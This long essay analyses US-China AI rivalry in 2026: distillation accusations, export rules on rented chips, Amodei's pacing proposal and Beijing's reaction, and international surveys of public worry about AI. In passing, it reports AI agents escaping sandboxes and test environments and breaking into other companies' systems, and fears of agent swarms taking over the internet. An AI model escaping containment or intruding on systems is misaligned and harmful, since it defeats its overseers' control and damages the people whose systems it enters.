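Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with models they own. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

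In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused the Chinese companies of having extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from American AI companies since at least late 2024. Because American developers block users in China, the companies allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", or bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their engineers. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

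They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a developer suspected the wrong customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. The error, if it is one, does not disprove the general accusation, but it makes the advisory weaker evidence of how much DeepSeek's early success depended on copying.

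In the advisory, the agencies say the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that they could "close the gap", according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies link the American lead to security, arguing that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Beijing has rejected the accusation of improper copying.

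### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in neighbouring countries then sold computing time to customers in China, apparently legally.

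In a notice dated 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on clusters many times that size, so the rule allows ordinary business use but not the training of a serious rival to the leading models.

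The rule still applies to chips after their sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers will need permission if it later rents too many of them to a Chinese company (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The government is in effect asking foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Exports to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

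BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. That will surprise many data centre operators, because the bureau had earlier advised that export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the American law firm WilmerHale, calls the change a significant policy shift and notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on the subject.

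Unusually, the notice also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed. Bessent led the department that drafted the restriction while he was Washington's chief negotiator with China on AI safety. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

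Bessent said the next day that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. So the administration was restricting the rental of chips that it was willing to sell in at least some cases. Both versions of the race were still influencing policy.

### The models as a danger in themselves

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Sacks defended the decision, saying the order had held back American companies without anyone asking whether China would hold back its own.

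After Mythos, the administration partly reversed course. It adopted voluntary reviews of models before release and, for a time, limited exports of Anthropic's models. An export limit, much like those on advanced chips, is a way to keep a model from foreigners, and it does not make the model safer for the company that built it or for users at home.

Neither measure deals well with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such an accident, and developers can decline a voluntary review. China's chatbot rules have a similar gap.

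In September, Bessent said that AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. The speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that month that companies could regulate themselves. Trump called fears about AI safety a hoax that month, although he said on 19 September that he would create an AI force and appoint an "AI czar", according to a Barron's report in Mint.

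The result was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the president sees AI mainly as a matter of national security. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had technical staff for testing models. A task force can collect information and advise the president, but it can make a company delay a model only if a law gives the government that power, and Congress has not agreed on one.

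Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society told Barron's that safety, national security and economic competition should be kept apart, because nobody can "race your way to win against" runaway AI. A lead over China offers no protection if an American system escapes. It might still help by giving American developers time to make their systems safe, but only if they use it for that.

### The claim that China will not slow down

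The usual American objection to slowing AI is that China would carry on. Trump said on 13 September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Johnson said two days later that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Dario Amodei, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) prompted both remarks, accepts part of the objection. He thinks democracies can pace, or deliberately slow, the development of more capable models only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them.

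Whether this is a good argument depends on how large the lead is and how large it needs to be. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Several had told Qian that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer. Qian concluded from their policies that their implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better, which would mean that no lead will ever be enough to start slowing down.

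Qian also examined why some people think China is about to catch up even though its models score lower than American ones. One reason is electricity, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. Another reason is talent, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Qian concluded that a slowdown would not let China turn its other strengths into a lead at the frontier.

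This argument is convincing for a short slowdown but less so for a long one, because Qian's figures describe the present, and researchers can move and factories can learn to make better chips. The size of the gap is also disputed. Global Times has cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, while Qian puts China months behind. Both can be true, because leading models score close together near the top of a test, where a small difference in scores may take months of work to close.

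The time that safety work needs is probably a bigger problem for Amodei's plan than the size of the American lead. Amodei hoped that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" for research on keeping AI under control. If Chinese developers are only months behind, the American lead is too short to provide that much time, and most of it would have to come from an agreement with China.

The government's own distillation warning gives officials less reason to fear that China would race ahead during a modest American slowdown. The three agencies wrote that copying American models is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If so, slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies. They could catch up more easily than they could pull ahead, because pulling ahead would require original research with fewer chips.

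Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions what it means to "win", asking which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it. He nevertheless agrees that the country cannot simply stop while China continues.

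The objection is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, which would in time leave Chinese companies with the most capable and perhaps the least controlled models. It is much weaker against a slowdown of a few months, or one that both countries join. No American government has offered China such an agreement, so the claim that it would refuse is a prediction. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay is some of the best evidence of how it might respond.

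### The pacing essay and its reception in China

Calls to slow AI began before September 2026. In June and July, Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but that the statements prompted no official response or major policy debate in China.

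Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September, four days after the distillation warning. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wrote that the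 steps need not happen strictly in this order, and did not propose halting the training of new models.

The essay also warns that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. To keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, Amodei wanted to maintain limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls defend their lead.

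Beijing responded within two days. On Sunday a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Other editorials in Global Times and China Daily described the plan as a way to hold back Chinese companies and then use the resulting lead to write the world's rules without China.

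On 16 September, the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presented American supporters and opponents of pacing as two sides of one effort to contain China. The three Chinese experts it quoted worked on telecoms or international trade, so none was an obvious authority on AI safety. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down because each wanted only its rivals to do so. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is a short delay but more than Ma expected.

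Chinese opinion outside the government was less hostile. Sheehan and Zhuang looked at business and technology media, spoke to people in Chinese AI policy, and found scepticism rather than outright rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work, as many people in the United States also do. Some influential members of the policy community said privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier AI and were interested in pacing as one response. These private conversations cannot show how many people share that interest, or whether any of them could persuade the leadership.

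#### Why the containment passages mattered

Chinese officials had ignored several calls for a slowdown, then denounced one that came with export controls. This difference between July and September suggests that the passages about China changed how Beijing responded. The comparison is imperfect because the September essay also received far more attention worldwide and appeared less than two weeks before a summit, when journalists were likely to ask the Foreign Ministry about it. But Sheehan and Zhuang found that the replies dealt overwhelmingly with how Amodei and others talk about China and barely discussed pacing, which supports the same explanation.

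This is partly because of the spokesman's job. When he is asked about an essay that calls his government a danger to the world, he has to answer that charge, and praising a technical proposal in the same essay would be risky. A Chinese regulator might have been interested in the idea of putting outside evaluators inside companies, but nobody at the Foreign Ministry's press conference had any reason to discuss it.

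The terms of the plan gave Chinese officials a more substantial reason to object. China would have to accept tighter limits on chips immediately in return for the hope of a later agreement, which it would negotiate from a weaker position. It would also have to trust American companies to use a larger lead to slow down. An outsider might doubt that they would, since nobody Qian interviewed in Washington could say how large the lead would have to be before slowing began.

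Hostile language also makes things harder for people in China who want stronger safeguards. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with a race for "global dominance", and Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan hurt those arguing for guardrails. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. The letter notes that the study did not cover political leaders.

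Amodei had reasons to write about China. He had to answer American politicians who would say that slowing down meant surrender, because a proposal that ignored their objection would probably have failed in Washington. He had also supported export controls for years and seems to believe in them, though Chinese editorials pointed out that they also protect American companies from cheaper rivals. In a two-level game, an argument meant to win support at home can lose it abroad. That happened here, and the argument won little support at home either, since Trump and Johnson still rejected slowing down.

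Beijing would probably not have agreed to slow down even without the passages on China, because Chinese doctrine treats technological weakness as a danger and companies that believe they are behind have little wish to pause. But a proposal limited to outside evaluators or shared safety standards would have been harder to dismiss as containment, and Beijing might have responded to its substance.

Ten days after Guo's remarks, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which required China to accept tighter chip controls or either country to slow down. Some American observers had been wrong, or at least premature, to conclude from the official reaction that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety.

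## What surveys show about public worry

In September 2026, while American and Chinese officials were dismissing Amodei's call to slow AI down, two American research organisations each published a survey of public opinion in 37 countries. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reported that people in 34 countries were more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Days later, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported results that looked much more optimistic, with positive feelings about AI outweighing negative ones in 34 countries.

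Both results can be right. The surveys covered different countries, and Pew did not include China. People can also enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to put somebody out of work. Surveys are the most direct evidence of what the public fears, but their results depend heavily on the question wording, the answer options and who responds.

### General unease

Pew Research Center interviewed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May 2026 and ran separate surveys in the United States. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median high-income country, 40 percent were more concerned and 14 percent were more excited, according to Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). In the median middle-income country, the figures were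 31 and 13 percent. Many people everywhere said they were equally concerned and excited.

Gallup, working with Microsoft, interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country and asked how AI made them feel. Damien Cave reported in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that, on average, 72 percent felt curious, happy or excited, while 41 percent felt worried, sad or angry. The shares total more than 100 percent because people could have several feelings at once. Gallup counts curiosity as positive, although people are often curious about things that frighten them.

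In March and April 2025, Ipsos questioned 23,216 people in 30 countries for its AI Monitor, an annual online survey. Fifty-two percent said AI products made them nervous, two points more than a year earlier. Optimism also grew over the same period, according to the public opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

In Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 52 percent were mainly concerned about AI, 9 percent were mainly excited and 37 percent were both equally. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares this survey with four other recent American ones and finds more negative than positive answers in all five. Pew found about two mainly concerned Americans for each mainly excited one in 2021, and more than five in 2026. Concern rose most among young adults. *Young adults'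 worry over AI continues to climb* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the mainly concerned share of people aged 18 to 29 rose from 31 to 55 percent in five years.

Roser used only probability samples, for which a pollster picks people at random, and left out polls of volunteers who had signed up to answer surveys online. The two methods can give very different results. One volunteer poll suggested that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3 percent when it asked a random sample the same question.

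Unease about AI varies outside the United States. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that 76 percent of people in South Korea expect AI to mean fewer jobs, but only 18 percent are mainly concerned about AI. Koreans seem able to expect a large economic loss without disliking the technology. In India, 29 percent expect fewer jobs, 21 percent expect more and 35 percent are unsure, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*. The low level of worry there partly reflects a lack of information, since 39 percent of Indian adults had heard nothing about AI.

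Gallup handled this problem differently by asking only adults who had heard of AI about its future effects. In Singapore, 77 percent of them thought it would help their country and 83 percent thought it would improve their own daily lives, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In Malawi, only 12 percent of adults had heard of AI, so its results come from a small minority. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, acknowledge that a question that is easy and relevant in one country may confuse people in another.

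In Gallup's survey, negative expectations of AI outweighed positive ones only in Egypt, the Palestinian territories and the United States. Cave reports that 36 percent of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while Crónica reports that 36 percent expected harm. One of these must be a misreading of the result, but both sources place the United States among the most pessimistic countries.

Diego-Rosell told Cave that people in the "worried West" use AI heavily and are very concerned about it, and that they think it may be good for them but less so for their country. An American poll from October fits this description. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 percent called AI bad for society, while respondents were almost evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

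In Gallup's American sample, 68 percent of daily AI users were worried, compared with 80 percent of less frequent users and 74 percent of people who had never used AI. Using AI more might reduce worry, but people who fear a technology also tend to avoid it, and those who had never used AI were less worried than the less frequent users. A government could not rely on these figures to show that promoting AI would reduce worry.

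### Named fears

The same October poll, which Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked 2,545 American adults to rate particular dangers. Respondents called these a "high risk":

| Danger | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| AI hacking into secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
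| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first in a year when OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and majorities of every party and age group agreed. The item does not distinguish between criminals using AI and AI systems attacking on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, makes that distinction. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others.

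Job loss is the most widespread specific fear about AI internationally. The median share of people expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years was 55 percent in high-income countries and 36 percent in middle-income ones. In the United States, the share rose by seven points in two years. In around half of the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Much of what they had heard was probably about layoffs, so they were not necessarily better judges of the labour market.

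Forty-six percent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 35 percent of people in the median high-income country. No more than a quarter of people in any country surveyed expected the gap to shrink.

Opposition to data centres is a different kind of worry. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones in the US, and even more oppose them in their own community. Some opponents may dislike AI, while others may dislike the noise or fear higher electricity bills. A company could address the second group's concerns by building elsewhere, but that would not ease worries about jobs or hacking.

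Public worry about fakes, harm to children and war is harder to rank, because none of these was among the five dangers that respondents rated in the October poll. Essays about American attitudes often mention deepfakes and AI companions, and their absence from the poll is not evidence that people are calm about them.

### Two questions about extinction

In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Roser, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, 73 percent in total. A few weeks later, only 33 percent of respondents to the Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction, although public opinion almost certainly did not change by forty points in between.

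The Quinnipiac question is about concern over a possibility. Someone who put the chance at one in a hundred could sensibly be concerned, and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. The Ipsos item is about how large the risk is, and the same person might well rate one in a hundred as low. "Extinction" is also more final than a threat to survival.

How people report the answers matters as much. The 73 percent includes people who were only somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was 38 percent, close to the share who saw a high risk. The two polls together suggest that about a third of Americans regard extinction as a serious prospect, and roughly another third are uneasy but unsure it is likely. Campaigners for regulation will tend to quote the first poll, and industry lobbyists the second.

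Stronger wording also widens the gap between the parties, which are closer on mild worry than on alarm. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI. In October, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

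### What Americans want done

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent held this view, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans said it was too fast.

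In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. The poll began only days after Amodei's essay, and 69 percent said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, so some of the support may fade as news coverage declines.

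CBS reported that very few Americans thought AI development should end completely, partly because they expected medical discoveries from it. Someone who opposes ending AI development could still support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, because hospitals could keep using ordinary AI under such a ban.

Competition with China complicates the answers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent said the opposite. In the CBS poll the same week, most respondents said the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down.

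These answers are less contradictory than they look, because the Reuters/Ipsos question made people give up one goal and CBS let them keep both. Americans could have both a slower pace and a lead over China if China slowed down too, which would take an agreement. Neither poll's published results show how many people would support one. The 73 percent probably overestimates how many Americans would accept an agreement that meant losing the American lead, because the question did not mention China or say that safety would require giving anything up. Republicans would probably react most strongly to a question that included both points.

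In June, 43 percent of Americans told Pew it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent said it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Similarly, slightly fewer than half of the AP-NORC respondents said it was highly important for the government to compete with China, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control.

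Many respondents are mistaken about which country is ahead in AI. In the June survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure, though American models have led on most measures. This makes the politics of a slowdown hard to predict. Voters who believe China is ahead might oppose a pause for fear of falling further behind, or they might accept one because they see no American lead to protect.

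### Why Chinese respondents look more optimistic

In Gallup's survey, 93 percent of Chinese respondents who had heard of AI expected it to help people in their country, and the same share expected it to improve their own lives. Asterisk's essay *China's Last Bus* cites the Stanford report's finding that more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. The essay also cites a 2025 study by university researchers and the accounting firm KPMG, which found that 73 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output, compared with 52 percent of Americans. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported on a University College London survey in which fewer than 10 percent of respondents in China worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

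Sampling bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap between China and the United States. Online panels in China overrepresent city dwellers and graduates, as Ipsos warns readers of its surveys. But if Gallup's 93 percent held for only 60 percent of Chinese adults, and just half of the others were optimistic, the national figure would still be about 76 percent, roughly twice the 36 percent that Cave gives for the United States.

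Another explanation is that people are careful about what they say. The Chinese government plans for AI to reach 90 percent of society by 2030, and censors have deleted posts about crashes of self-driving cars, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*. A respondent who knows this may give a stranger the approved answer. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one, and the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share who do. A list experiment about AI in China would be more useful than another direct question.

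Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Egypt's government also punishes critics, yet Egyptians were among the most negative respondents in Gallup's survey. Fear of the authorities may produce optimistic answers only where the government promotes the technology as strongly as China's does. Censorship can change opinions as well as answers. People who never see the posts about car crashes have less reason to worry, and can be sincere when they say they aren't worried.

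Economic growth may explain optimism about AI better than income does. Gallup found little optimism in several poor countries, including Afghanistan, Malawi and Bangladesh, so being poorer than the United States does not make people hopeful about AI. But many Chinese adults have watched their country build 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway and move from cash to phone payments within about twenty years. Vietnam, which has also grown quickly, was second in Gallup's survey at 91 percent. Bangladesh fits this explanation poorly, because its economy also grew fast for years.

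Asterisk itself argues that optimism and fear can produce the same survey answer. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and the government told them that the change was inevitable and they had to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2026 retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies for help installing the AI agent OpenClaw. People like them might tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and mean that ignoring it is too risky.

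The University College London result fits poorly with this argument, since people who feared being left behind should worry about finding work. The Asterisk article's argument could still hold if Chinese workers have learned to blame unemployment on the individual, so that each expects someone else to be left behind. A question with only two possible answers cannot show which reading is right. Pew's question, which lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, would be better, but Pew has not asked it in China.

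The difference between the two countries is probably real, because it appears in several surveys with different methods and is too large for any one bias to explain. Its size is much less certain. Chinese officials also have less freedom than the headline figures suggest, because people who support AI in the hope of finding work could quickly turn against it if that work does not appear. Youth unemployment in China is already close to 17 percent.

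### Chinese views on loss of control

No published national survey appears to ask Chinese adults about AI escaping human control. The closest evidence comes from Corvino and Li (2024), who surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They reported in *Survey* that 80 percent agreed AI would do more good than harm.

The students still had fears, chiefly about the use of AI for surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, so its first place suggests that at least these respondents were not simply giving safe answers. But they ranked AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

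The same survey contains one of the few direct questions about cooperation. Nearly 61 percent of the students believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and about 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless. Students therefore wanted the two governments to work together despite their optimism about AI.

These are two of China's most selective universities, and their graduates are likely to include future officials and engineers. The respondents' views may therefore matter for policy, but they cannot represent the whole population's. The survey also dates from 2024, before all the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up programme in Vietnam for the National University of Singapore, told Cave that concern was growing in Singapore as news of rogue agents spread. Concern could also have grown in China after the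 Kimi K3 model escaped its sandbox in August.

### Worry and salience

Salience is how much an issue affects what people do, above all how they vote. It differs from worry, since a parent can be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate because of the price of food.

A survey by the research firm Public First comes closest to measuring how much AI matters to the public across countries. Of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. More respondents chose AI than immigration, energy security or rivalry between states. Few voters would have named AI a few years earlier, but the result is still weak evidence of salience. Respondents could list several concerns, so choosing AI did not mean leaving out another. The question also asked about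 the next five years, and AI naturally seems more important over that period than it does beside immediate concerns such as this month's bills.

Pollsters can do better by asking people to name the most important problem without showing them a list, which removes issues that people only remember when prompted. They can also describe pairs of invented candidates whose positions on taxes, AI and other matters are assigned at random, and ask respondents to choose between them. The choices show how many votes a candidate gains or loses by taking a position on AI.

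The AP-NORC poll suggests one reason why strong worry about AI might move few votes in the United States. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so although 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, a voter who wants stricter rules has no obvious party to reward. Data centres are different, because a voter can oppose a particular building and a local candidate can promise to block it. For that reason, they may be more salient to voters than extinction, even though extinction would be far worse.

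### Public fears and official threats

The four groups of risk allow a comparison between what people fear and what officials call a threat. The comparison works far better for the United States than for China, where the available surveys measure optimism more often than fear.

| Group of risk | Evidence of American public opinion | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 73% see a high risk of AI hacking | Attacks by China and by nonstate actors | Foreign cyberattacks, espionage, rumours |
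| Loss of control | 33% see a high risk of extinction; about 8 in 10 want human control as a priority | A recent concern, with voluntary reviews | Named in technical guidance and by Xi |
| Military accident or escalation | Little direct evidence | Bessent's rule on human involvement | Changes in warfare |
| Harm to social or political order | 65% see a high risk of job losses; 54% of greater inequality | Mentioned less than the race with China | Threats to Party rule first |

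Public fear and state security overlap most clearly on cyberattacks. Citizens put them at the top of the October list, officials in both countries write about them at length, and they are among the few AI dangers that can harm hospital patients and defence ministries at the same time. Both concerns would support the same agreement, though citizens would probably want it to cover the two governments' own hackers as well.

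Public and government concerns partly overlap on loss of control. Americans rate extinction below job losses as a risk, but keeping AI under human control is near the top of what they want from their government. Xi uses almost the same phrase. The AP-NORC poll gave respondents no definition of human control either, so some may have been thinking of an employer's software making decisions about staff.

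The widest gap between public worry and AI diplomacy is over jobs. Job loss is the most commonly named fear in most of the countries Pew surveyed, but the AI agreements from Washington and Shenzhen do not address it. Governments can use an incident channel to warn each other about a runaway AI agent, but they would not use it to report job losses. They may reasonably treat employment as a domestic matter, but citizens who hear that their leaders are cooperating on "AI safety" could expect more help with jobs than they will get.

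American officials have treated the lead over China as the main reason to act, or to avoid acting, on AI. The public ranks human control, jobs and the environment above it when pollsters ask for priorities. Most Americans still want the lead, but they seem to regard it as one aim among several. This gives a president more room to negotiate with Beijing than the official language implies, provided that opponents cannot describe the result as letting China win.

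Some fears are about governments themselves. The Chinese students worried most about surveillance, but no Chinese security text lists the state's own use of AI as a danger. In the United States, 67 percent disapprove of how the president handles AI. A government's promise to keep AI safe will not much reassure people who fear what that government might do with AI, or fail to do.

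## How public worry reaches governments

Surveys of what people fear about AI do not show whether that fear changes what governments do. A president may give in to worried voters, accuse them of helping an enemy, or act for reasons that have little to do with public opinion, such as a secret briefing about a cyberattack. The dates are clear enough to test these possibilities in two cases, China's response to fears about jobs and the American dispute over data centres and AI risk in 2026.

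### Four possible links

| Link | What should come first | What the measures should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Worry pushes leaders to act | Protests, votes or online anger | They deal with the thing people complain about |
| Leaders stir worry to justify security measures | Official warnings, before most people are alarmed | Restrictions or powers that the leaders already wanted |
| Leaders treat worry itself as a threat | Protests, votes or online anger | They deal with the people who complain, by calming, silencing or discrediting them |
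| Leaders and the public respond to the same events | An accident, a powerful new model or an economic slump | Leaders act when the public does, or earlier if they hear of the event first |

Securitization theory describes the process of stirring up worry to justify exceptional measures. When public anger comes first, it may push leaders to act, or they may treat it as a threat, and only their measures show which has happened. A government under pressure over electricity bills would try to lower the bills, while one that saw the anger as the problem would look for agitators.

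Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can prove one. An announcement made before a protest was not a response to it, but politicians may have anticipated the anger from polls. Ministries within the same government may also react differently, so one may deal with a complaint while another denounces it.

### Jobs in China

Matt Sheehan has twice asked a group of about a dozen influential Chinese policy specialists to rank seven AI risks by how much they worried about each over the next decade. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that they ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but official documents also shifted toward greater concern about jobs.

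Several of these specialists traced the change to Wuhan, where Baidu began rolling out driverless taxis in 2024. In late June a local taxi company complained in a public letter that technology firms were taking drivers' "rice bowls" (livelihoods). A couple of weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about rice bowls became a leading topic on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering rides and cancelling them, but he found no record of it. Censors may have removed the evidence, or the story may be false.

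| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Specialists rank jobs sixth of seven risks |
| June–July 2024 | Robotaxi dispute in Wuhan |
| September 2024 | The standards committee TC260 writes vaguely that AI is changing "traditional views on employment" |
| August 2025 | The "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy calls for employment risk assessments |
| September 2025 | TC260 warns of a significant fall in demand for traditional labour |
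| Late 2025 | A national standard explains how to carry out the assessments, which remain voluntary |
| January 2026 | The labour ministry promises policies on AI and employment |
| March 2026 | The new Five-Year Plan promises to address AI's impact on jobs |

The order of events is consistent with public worry pushing officials to act, though they acted slowly. There is no alarm in TC260's September 2024 text, and the first important policy came more than a year after the dispute. At the end of March 2026, Sheehan had seen no concrete results from the promise the labour ministry made two months earlier.

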